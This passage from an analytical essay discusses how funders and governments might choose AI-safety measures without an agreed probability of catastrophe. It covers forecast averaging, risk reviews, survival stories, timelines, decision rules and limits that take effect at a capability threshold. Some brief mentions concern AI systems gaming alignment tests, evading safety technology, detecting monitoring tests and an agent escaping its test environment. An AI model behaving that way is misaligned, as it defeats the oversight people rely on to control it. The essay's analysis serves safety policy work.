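Bates treats each forecast as a world we might be living in, and concludes that ours is probably one of the safer ones. On this view, funders should prepare at least two strategies. In a dangerous world, it might be right to give up much of AI's economic benefit. In a safe one, governments could treat AI as they treat natural pandemics, doing little until one starts and then spending heavily. Funders should also pay to find out which kind of world this is. The two kinds differed most on whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them. If the chance of containing it is about 60% or better, the world is very likely a safe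 one.

This is an argument about the value of information, and a small example shows when it works. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and that a measure costing 60 units would halve the risk. At a risk of 10%, the measure saves an expected 50 units, so it is not worth buying. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the average is still 10%, and a funder who must decide now should still refuse. But a funder who can first find out which it is will buy the measure only at 19%, for a net gain of 35 units. There is a 50% chance of that, so finding out is worth 17.5 units. If the two possibilities were 9.9% and 10.1%, finding out would be worth nothing, because the funder should refuse in either case.

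### Which average to act on

The 1.6% figure, a geometric mean of odds, attracted the most criticism. To calculate this mean, an analyst converts each of n probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. Forecasters often use this method to combine several people's opinions about one event. The choice of average mattered because the essay was an entry in the Future Fund's contest, where 1.6% was low enough for one of the largest prizes and 9.65% was too close to the fund's own estimate to win anything.

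A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation argued that bets should follow the ordinary average. Suppose an event has either a 1% or a 49% chance of happening, and the two are equally likely. The ordinary average is 25%, so a bet that wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%. At that probability the same bet appears to lose $11 on average, so anyone who relied on it would turn down good bets.

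Another commenter pointed out that the artificial forecasts above 35% are enough to rule out 1.6% as the overall probability. If there is a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is at least 35%, those worlds alone contribute 2.7%.

Froolow replied that both averages are only summaries and that the spread matters more. That reasonably defends the essay's main point, but a funder deciding today needs a single probability, and the commenters are right about which one. The difference can change the decision. A measure that costs 12 units and halves the risk of losing 1,000 saves an expected 8 units at a risk of 1.6%, which is less than its cost, and 48 at 9.65%.

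Even the 9.65% depends on mixing different people's answers. When Froolow kept each person's six answers together, the average rose to 17.3%. Suppose Aida gives 10% for all six steps and Bjorn gives 99%, so their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Shuffling their answers lowers the average to 2.6%, because most of the mixed forecasts contain at least one of Aida's low numbers. Shuffling makes sense if Bjorn is just gloomy by temperament, but it is a mistake if the steps have a common cause, such as alignment being so hard that several of them become likely together.

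The same commenter from the FTX Foundation raised a deeper problem, which is that the same risk can be split up in many ways. Imagine a series of urns from which someone will draw a ball, with a 10% chance overall that the ball is dangerous. Depending on how the draw is divided into two stages, the first stage could lead to:

- a risk of 9.9% or 10.1%, with equal odds
- a risk of 1% or 19%, with equal odds
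- a risk of 99.1% one time in ten, and otherwise 0.1%

In the third description, the outcome is nearly certain after the first stage, so prevention is almost pointless only if nobody can influence that stage. If someone can, that is the best place to intervene. A spread is therefore useful for choosing measures only if it describes things that the measures cannot change.

The survey doesn't show whether its spread is of this kind. Suppose the answers imply a three in four chance that building safe AGI is hopeless. That might reflect a fact about the technology that nobody can change. Or the odds might depend on who can build AGI, with a three in four chance that almost anyone can, including groups with no safety staff, and a one in four chance that only well-funded developers can, and that they would find safety easy. If so, controlling who can build AGI could remove most of the danger.

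How much safety research can achieve also depends on the beliefs behind a risk estimate. Suppose two people put the risk of catastrophe at 50%. The first thinks the outcome is finely balanced. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a risk of 1%, or very hard, with a risk of 99%. Suppose also that a research programme would halve the odds of catastrophe in every case. If the first person is right, the risk falls from 50% to 33%, or 17 percentage points. If the second is right, it falls from 1% to 0.5% or from 99% to 98%, an average of 0.7 points. The programme is over 20 times as valuable in the first case, but a survey that collected only probabilities would record 50% for both people.

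### Weak AI or good safeguards

A risk can also be low for different reasons, and those reasons matter more as AI improves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the danger from misalignment in its models is low for several separate reasons. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive misalignment.

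METR, which tests AI models, gave its opinion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk as of July 2026 was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

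The table shows why the reason matters, using two imaginary developers that both face a 1% risk.

| | Weak AI | Good safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model could cause a catastrophe | 2% | 100% |
| Chance that it would, if it could | 50% | 1% |
| Risk now | 1% | 1% |
| Risk once the model certainly could | 50% | 1% |

The developer with weak AI should run tests that show when its models are becoming dangerous, decide in advance when to stop, and improve its safeguards before that point. The developer with good safeguards should check that they still work, since safeguards that hold today may fail against a stronger model. Another test of whether its model is powerful would add nothing.

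Research that halves the chance of a capable model causing a catastrophe lowers today's risk by half a percentage point for either developer. Once both developers are certain to have capable models, the same research lowers the risk by 25 points for the first and still only half a point for the second. A funder who compared only the developers' current risk would miss this difference.

Reassurance based on limited capabilities can also go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the length of task AI models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time a skilled person takes to do them. At that rate, the length would have nearly doubled between mid-July and the publication of METR's review in October. Being able to complete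 longer software tasks doesn't amount to being able to take over, so the trend doesn't show how long the risk will stay low. But the paper also finds that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which is a problem for a developer relying on tests to decide when to stop.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) considers the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a company acted only on the size of the risk, it would see no reason to change anything, but considering why the risk was that size would lead it to start preparing.

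A developer might hope to rely on alignment instead, but would struggle to show that its model was aligned. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught a model to do well on the tests. A developer could therefore believe it was in the right-hand column of the table when it was in the left-hand one. Better ways to tell which column applies would be valuable even if they left today's estimate at 1%.

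### Different reasons for survival

Humanity could also survive in several ways, and each favours different measures. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, compare four of them to layers of protection. Humanity perishes only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed.

| Why humanity survives | Recommended response |
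|---|---|
| Technical plateau: extremely powerful AI is too hard to build | Work on lesser harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment: powerful AI has goals that let humanity live | Fund alignment research, treat AI systems as partners and reduce competition for resources |
| Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous systems | Prevent accidents and build tools for monitoring and shutdown |

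Some of these responses conflict. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed and development continues. By 2040 a stronger system evades the technology and destroys humanity. If the 2030 system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned the research in time.

They suggest that some safety work should aim to make bans more likely after an accident or a near miss. They do not conclude that developers should let accidents happen, since any given accident might do great harm and hardly affect the chance of a ban. They also think that people who put their hopes in a ban may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for accidents afterwards over licences that prevent dangerous products from being released. Preferring such laws is much riskier, because it means accepting more accidents for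 the sake of a political response that may never come.

Two people with the same risk estimate could reach opposite conclusions about safety work that prevents alarming accidents. In an invented example, a programme makes alignment ten percentage points less likely to fail but, by preventing such accidents, makes a ban ten points more likely to fail.

| Chance of failure | Expects a ban: before | After | Expects alignment: before | After |
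|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Ban | 20% | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment | 80% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 10.1% | 13.2% | 10.1% | 5.7% |

Both people start at 10.1% and agree about what the programme does, but the first should oppose it and the second should support it.

The route to survival that seems most likely is not always the best one to work on, though. Halving any layer's chance of failure halves the total risk. The person who expects a ban could halve the risk by cutting the ban's chance of failure from 20% to 10%, or by cutting alignment's from 80% to 40%. If the second takes fewer resources, it is the better choice, even though alignment would still be less likely to succeed than the ban. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the best strategy depends on both how likely each survival story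 is and how much people can change that likelihood.

The layers may also fail together. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that for someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another, the relations between the layers make catastrophe more likely than it first appears. For example, intense rivalry between countries could block a ban and also leave developers too little time for alignment. Reducing that rivalry would then improve the chances of both a ban and alignment, but an analyst who studied one layer at a time could miss this combined benefit.

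The time horizon also affects the choice. Cappelen and colleagues are pessimistic about oversight because they ask whether humanity will survive for thousands of years, over which small risks accumulate. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, the risk grows to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Someone who needs protection for only a few decades, while researchers look for a lasting solution, could reasonably invest in oversight that would be inadequate in the long run.

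### How hard alignment is

In 2023 Anthropic published three broad scenarios for the difficulty of alignment. In the easy one, existing techniques are mostly enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large research effort could probably prevent it. In the hardest one, nobody can make very powerful AI safe, and Anthropic said its role would then be to provide evidence of this and raise the alarm to keep the world from building it.

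Alignment research is most useful in the intermediate scenario. In the easy scenario, money might do more good if spent on preventing misuse, and in the hardest one, a ban would do far more good than another research grant. So someone confident of the intermediate scenario and someone torn between the two extremes may give the same probability of catastrophe but favor different measures.

Three years later, METR's review suggests that the evidence still does not show which scenario is right. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence for the easy scenario if the models have mostly been unable to cause one. Tests of whether alignment techniques keep working as models become more capable would be more informative.

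### Whether powerful AI arrives soon or late

Some measures work only if they are ready in time. In an interview recorded in July 2026, Toby Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he meant AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science. His 80% range ran from about three years away to more than a century away.

If powerful AI arrives early, there is more reason to do work that quickly takes effect on the systems companies already have. Many current models reason in ordinary language before they answer, so researchers can read much of that reasoning. Ord wants companies and researchers to agree not to develop models whose reasoning people cannot read. Such an agreement could help immediately, but it might matter less if powerful AI came decades later and worked differently. Ord thinks extremely powerful AI may require new ideas if bigger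 models have not produced it by the early or mid-2030s.

If advanced AI arrives late, it is worth building organisations, research fields and political movements, or spending a decade rising to a senior job in government. There is also time to work out how countries could verify a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States cut bombers in half and left the pieces where Soviet spy planes could see them, to show it had destroyed them. Ord argues that people tend to find solutions like this only after long thought, and that many who dismiss the idea of verifying an AI treaty have spent less than a day on the problem.

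Suppose a funder can choose between two projects. The quick one removes 2% of the risk and will be ready before any dangerous AI arrives. The slow one removes 10% but takes eight years, and is useless if the AI arrives first. The slow project is better if there is more than a 20% chance that the AI will take longer than eight years. By Ord's estimate, the chance is more than half, so the slow project removes over 5% of the risk on average. For someone who is 90% sure that the AI will arrive within eight years, the slow project removes only 1% on average, and the quick one is better. The size of the risk doesn't affect the comparison, because it scales both benefits equally.

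Ord makes a similar calculation. In his example, the chance of being overtaken by AI cuts the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but that loss is small if the project would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good as a shorter one. The argument is sound for people who share his uncertainty about when AI will arrive. Someone who is 95% sure that it will arrive within five years would have to expect the longer project to do 20 times as much good to justify choosing it.

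Many people in the field expect less time. Cotra reported in September 2026 that some researchers and industry leaders thought the risk of losing control was urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. The rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete supports their concern, but Ord notes that nobody knows what task length would correspond to AGI, so even a perfect forecast of that trend would leave the date uncertain.

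The timing of progress also affects which political strategies can work. If AI starts to speed up its own development, five years of progress could happen in one. Ord warns that society might then miss the smaller failures that would otherwise prompt regulation. A plan to win support for a ban after an accident can work only if progress is slow enough for a survivable accident to happen before a catastrophe. If a jump in capability seems likely, governments would do better to agree on limits beforehand.

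Ord recommends that governments and the safety field as a whole prepare for advanced AI to arrive either early or late, with different people specialising in each. An engineer who can improve a company's monitoring this year should probably do that, while someone with a rare chance to lead a treaty negotiation in ten years should probably pursue it. Both choices could be right even if the two people agree about the size of the risk and its likely date.

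## Choosing measures without an agreed probability

Governments often have to decide while their advisers still disagree about the risk by a factor of ten or a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable*, argue that no published estimate of extinction from AI is good enough to base policy on. They still want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates, so the practical problem is how to find those policies.

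### The case against using the numbers

The argument starts from legitimacy. A government that limits what people may do owes them an explanation, and the public cannot check a forecaster's hunch. This matters most when the burden falls unevenly, as it would if a government stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download.

Estimates of the probability of extinction by AI rest on personal judgment. Insurers can base a probability on thousands of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. Judgments varied widely in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where the middle half of the experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of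 the superforecasters said 1% or less.

Track records can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who knows and reports the true probability of every event with one who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better by the log score, and about a trillion by a score based on squared error.

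*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes the argument more abstractly. Another year without a catastrophe fits both the theory that AI is safe and the theory that disaster comes later, so it barely favours either. Some evidence even makes people disagree more. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, while another expects the news to prompt regulators to act.

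The essay goes too far when it claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not bring people's risk estimates closer together. A 10% annual risk implies a 35% chance of surviving the first ten years, while a 0.1% annual risk implies a 99% chance, so ten years without a catastrophe would favour the lower estimate by nearly three to one. The claim is true only of theories in which the danger begins at a level of capability that no system has reached, though many worried researchers hold such a theory.

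A common reply to all such arguments is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. If a government rejects a measure that costs 12 units and would halve the chance of losing 1,000 units, it is acting as if that chance were below 2.4%, and it might as well defend that figure openly.

This is correct, but it proves fairly little. The refusal implies only that the government puts the risk below a threshold, and even that assumes it accepts the other figures. It may instead doubt that the measure would work. And when a measure is worthwhile at any risk from 0.1% to 50%, adopting it doesn't commit anyone to a particular estimate within that range. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they object to restricting the public on the basis of these particular probabilities.

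Their test is that a policy should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also reject restrictions on AI development because they expect restrictions to increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that a policy should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high.

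A measure that must be worthwhile even at negligible risk cannot be anything like insurance, because people whose houses never burn get nothing back for their premiums. In the invented example of the funder, acting now loses 0.14 units if the risk is 0.12% and gains 9.8 units if it is 20%. It would fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test because of the loss at the lower risk.

Another reader raised a problem with using a probability estimate. A policymaker needs to know the risk without further safety measures, but companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. Climate analysts can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but it is much less clear what AI development without any safety effort would look like.

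### Three rules for a range of estimates

Suppose people agree only that the right estimate lies somewhere within a range. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation, including:

- **Elimination:** discard every option that is not the best under at least one estimate in the range.
- **Unanimity:** choose the option that is best under every estimate, if there is one.
- **Minimax regret:** work out how far each option could fall short of the best one, and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

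The shortfall is the option's regret. Leonard Savage, whose sure-thing principle resembles the unanimity rule, put forward minimax regret in 1951.

The final median estimates were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned forecasters. Each of the funder's three options (doing nothing, preparing a response to warning signs and acting now) is best somewhere in that range, so elimination rules out none of them and unanimity selects none. Acting now is the minimax regret choice because it can fall short of the best option by at most 0.14 units, compared with 2.3 for preparing and 9.8 for doing nothing. Two people whose estimates differ more than a hundredfold could both accept that choice as a compromise.

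Those figures assume a 50% chance that warning signs will appear. Suppose the funder will not assign a probability to that, or to how severe the hazard is. The table gives the regret of each option in all four cases.

| Hazard and warning signs | Act now | Prepare | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, signs appear | 0.67 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Mild, no signs | 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Severe, signs appear | 10.93 | 0 | 28.78 |
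| Severe, no signs | 0 | 19.85 | 19.75 |
| Largest regret | 10.93 | 19.85 | 28.78 |

Elimination now removes doing nothing, because acting now is better in every row. Minimax regret again favours acting now.

Minimax regret doesn't account for how likely each row is, which can be a serious fault. If the funder had good reason to think the signs 90% likely, preparing would gain 13.6 units on average and acting now only 9.4. A funder following the rule would still act now as long as the rows without signs stayed in the table. Anyone who can narrow the range should therefore do so first. People can also manipulate the result by adding an extreme possibility that nobody believes.

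All three rules also depend on having the right list of possibilities. Grossi argues that uncertainty about this list affects any estimate of the chance of AI doom, and it affects a table of regrets too.

### Improving the options

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a procedure called robust decision making for problems of this kind. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out its main ideas in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In outline, analysts:

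1. agree on the options, the uncertain premises, a measure of success and a model that connects them
2. run each option through many combinations of premises, often thousands, without deciding how likely each combination is
3. search the results for the conditions under which a promising option does badly
4. change the option, or combine it with another, to protect against those conditions, then run it again
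5. compare what is left, and ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be before a different option became better

The procedure uses probabilities only at the end, and only as thresholds. RAND researchers used it to study the long-term plan of a Southern California water agency. The plan did badly if rainfall dropped sharply, less of the rain reached the groundwater, and climate change cut imported supplies more than expected. The agency's managers could consider whether to guard against that combination without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

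In the funder's case, acting now does badly when the hazard is severe and the signs appear, while preparing does badly when the signs don't appear. The funder could address both weaknesses by finding more staff and doing both, at a cost of 0.3 units. The earlier calculation for this option assumed that the response would remove 80% of the risk left after acting now. A more cautious assumption is that the two projects overlap, so doing both removes only as much risk as the better one would alone.

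Even then, doing both falls short of the best option by only 0.2 units if the signs appear and 0.1 if they don't. The largest regret drops from 10.93 to 0.2. Learning in advance whether the signs will appear is worth 0.15 units instead of 2.9, because doing both is close to the best option either way.

On the cautious assumption, with mild and severe hazards equally likely, doing both has the highest expected value whenever the probability of the signs is between about 2% and 98%. The funder can therefore stop arguing about that premise unless someone is almost certain of the answer. An analyst who asked only which option is best in each scenario would never recommend doing both, because it is not the best option in any of the four rows.

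This works because the two projects are compatible, but a country cannot both race to build AGI and pause its development. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that racing gains a country 30 units but makes a catastrophe 50% more likely, while a pause loses it 150 units but halves the risk. A catastrophe loses it 1,000 units. The table shows the gain from each policy compared with carrying on as before.

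| Policy | Gain if the risk is 2% | Gain if the risk is 50% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 | −220 | 320 |
| Carry on | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pause | −140 | 100 | 160 |

Carrying on has the smallest worst-case regret, but if the risk is 50%, it still does 100 units worse than the best option. Racing and pausing can't be mixed to reduce that shortfall. If the two risk estimates are equally likely to be right, finding out which one is would be worth 60 units. A better estimate is most valuable when the main options exclude one another, which is also when people argue about the estimate most.

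### What opposed camps accept

Many proposed AI policies are compatible, and people with very different expectations support some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. It appeared in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. At a workshop that July, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini and others spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any.

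Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which both groups of authors revised until they could accept it. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, includes these points:

- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none of them enough power to cause a catastrophe.
- Current AI should not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
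- Developers should disclose their safety measures, submit to independent audits and face stronger protections for whistleblowers.
- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

They also agree that the spread of AI products through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn from using them.

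The two camps agree only up to what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. *AI 2027* treats solving alignment as essential because it expects other methods of control to fail as systems become superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful but put more trust in other controls. If AI takes over AI research, *AI 2027* expects an explosion in capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to stall on obstacles outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data.

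Agreement between such different people is good evidence that these measures are better than nothing, but not that they are enough. If *AI 2027* is right, the shared measures leave most of the danger unaddressed. A government that adopted only those measures would in practice be siding with Narayanan and Kapoor on their main disagreement with *AI 2027*.

The shared measures don't depend on the shared forecasts. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but all five measures would make sense even if AI turned out to be far more capable by then.

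Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on goals in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that humanity will benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency alongside it and rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible. People on both sides could accept these goals and still disagree about whether to race, because some think stability requires an American lead in AI and others think a race would destroy stability.

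### Commitments that wait for a capability

A developer can go ahead now and promise to stop if a particular capability appears, rather than choosing outright between racing and pausing. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers now name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons.

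Open Philanthropy pointed out in a call for research proposals that this approach suits a range of beliefs about AI progress. People who expect the capability in 30 years can support the promise because they think it imposes almost no burden for now, while people who expect the capability next year can support it because they think it is urgent.

A promise that takes effect when a powerful capability appears is less useful when people disagree about what happens afterwards. The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first three premises, on the arrival of dangerous systems, twice the combined probability he did, but gave his last three, on what such systems would do, only about a fiftieth of his. Such a promise would therefore not settle most of their disagreement, and when the systems arrived, the two sides would have to argue about whether the promised response was worth carrying out.

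OpenAI proposed a version with movable limits in November 2026. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

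The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a movable limit can still restrain developers if the condition for moving it is strict and someone independent decides whether developers have met it, but the proposal does not yet provide for either. The best evidence that a company might keep such a promise is OpenAI's statement that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

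The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki favours it because he thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, even when nobody is testing for them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but made three objections to using this one as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code, and so misses much of what makes them capable. Developers could easily game it, and a cap on it would push them to put more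 effort into reinforcement learning instead.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress such a cap would miss. Among downloadable reasoning models, performance at a fixed perplexity improved about half as fast as the performance of the best models. If that held for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take about two under a cap, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 2.9 years. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer neatly, and it could overstate how much a cap would slow progress, since companies facing one would work harder on everything it left out.

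Comparing companies is also difficult because their models divide text into different pieces, called tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides each word into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1 in 16. If the word is a single token for one model, its perplexity is 16. If it is two equally predictable tokens for the other, the perplexity is 4, although neither model predicts better. Measuring per character would solve this particular problem, and Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity.

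A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore take effect too late. A pause should begin when people can no longer monitor what the models do, and perplexity is only an indirect sign of that. A direct test of monitoring would be a better trigger, if anyone can devise one that models don't detect.

### How much evidence to demand

Researchers have also disputed how much evidence of harm a government should have before it regulates AI. Supporters of "evidence-based AI policy" wanted rules to rest on demonstrated risks rather than speculation. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They pointed out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used the same demand for proof to delay regulation. They wanted governments to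 start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document models and report incidents.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended the evidence-based approach in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), but they too wanted policy to generate evidence as well as follow it. Their proposals included more testing before release and legal protection for outside researchers. The two papers therefore agree more about what to do first than their titles suggest, and both overlap with the joint statement by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* authors.

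People still disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a respectable principle of liberal government, but it can lead to large losses. A government that acted only when a catastrophe was more likely than not would reject the 12-unit measure even at a 20% risk, giving up an expected 88 units.

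The principle is much easier to defend for measures that would be hard to reverse or might themselves increase the risk than for a reporting rule that takes companies a few days' work. Waiting also makes sense only if the evidence can arrive in time to use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that with existential risks it may not.

### Why risk models seldom rank measures

A model that ranked measures reliably would be useful even if nobody trusted its estimate of the total risk. Few current models can do this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts that focused on AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control. It concludes that existing practice cannot support quantitative comparisons of how well different safeguards work.

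Most tests measure whether an AI model has a capability, not how much harm would follow. The harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well the target defends itself. Analysts often write detailed scenarios and calculate statistics separately, so the statistics cover whatever has data rather than the steps where a safeguard might help. Most risk models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

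The steps in a scenario are also rarely independent. A model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. An attack that needs two steps, each with a 10% chance of success, succeeds 1% of the time if the steps are independent, but 10% of the time if the same ability decides both. Ten uncertain quantities make 45 pairs to consider, and most modellers assume independence.

Researchers also have no record of past AI catastrophes to check a model's estimates against, whereas actuaries can check flood models against past floods. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, researchers can run trials to measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and compare the results with the model's assumptions.

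They also recommend building different models for different questions. A regulator deciding whether a system has crossed a danger threshold needs a cautious upper estimate of the risk. When the regulator is choosing between safeguards, rough estimates may be enough, but the model must accurately represent how each safeguard interrupts the path to harm. Two models could disagree widely about the expected damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order, as many of the Ebola models did with interventions.

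Even when models rank safeguards in the same order, the ranking doesn't show whether any of them is worth its price. Suppose one model predicts $100 million of damage a year, another predicts $10 billion, and both predict that the best safeguard would prevent 30% of it. The safeguard would save $30 million a year under the first model and $3 billion under the second. If it costs $1 billion a year, a regulator who knows only the ranking can't tell whether to buy it.

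The ranking can also be wrong if the models all leave out the same scenarios. Workshop participants thought many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a small part of what could go wrong. Jackson and colleagues think such models may still be adequate for setting priorities among safeguards. That is reasonable if the same safeguards would work against the missing scenarios as against the included ones. But a set of models that covered only cyberattacks would rank network security above alignment research, however large the danger from misaligned AI was.
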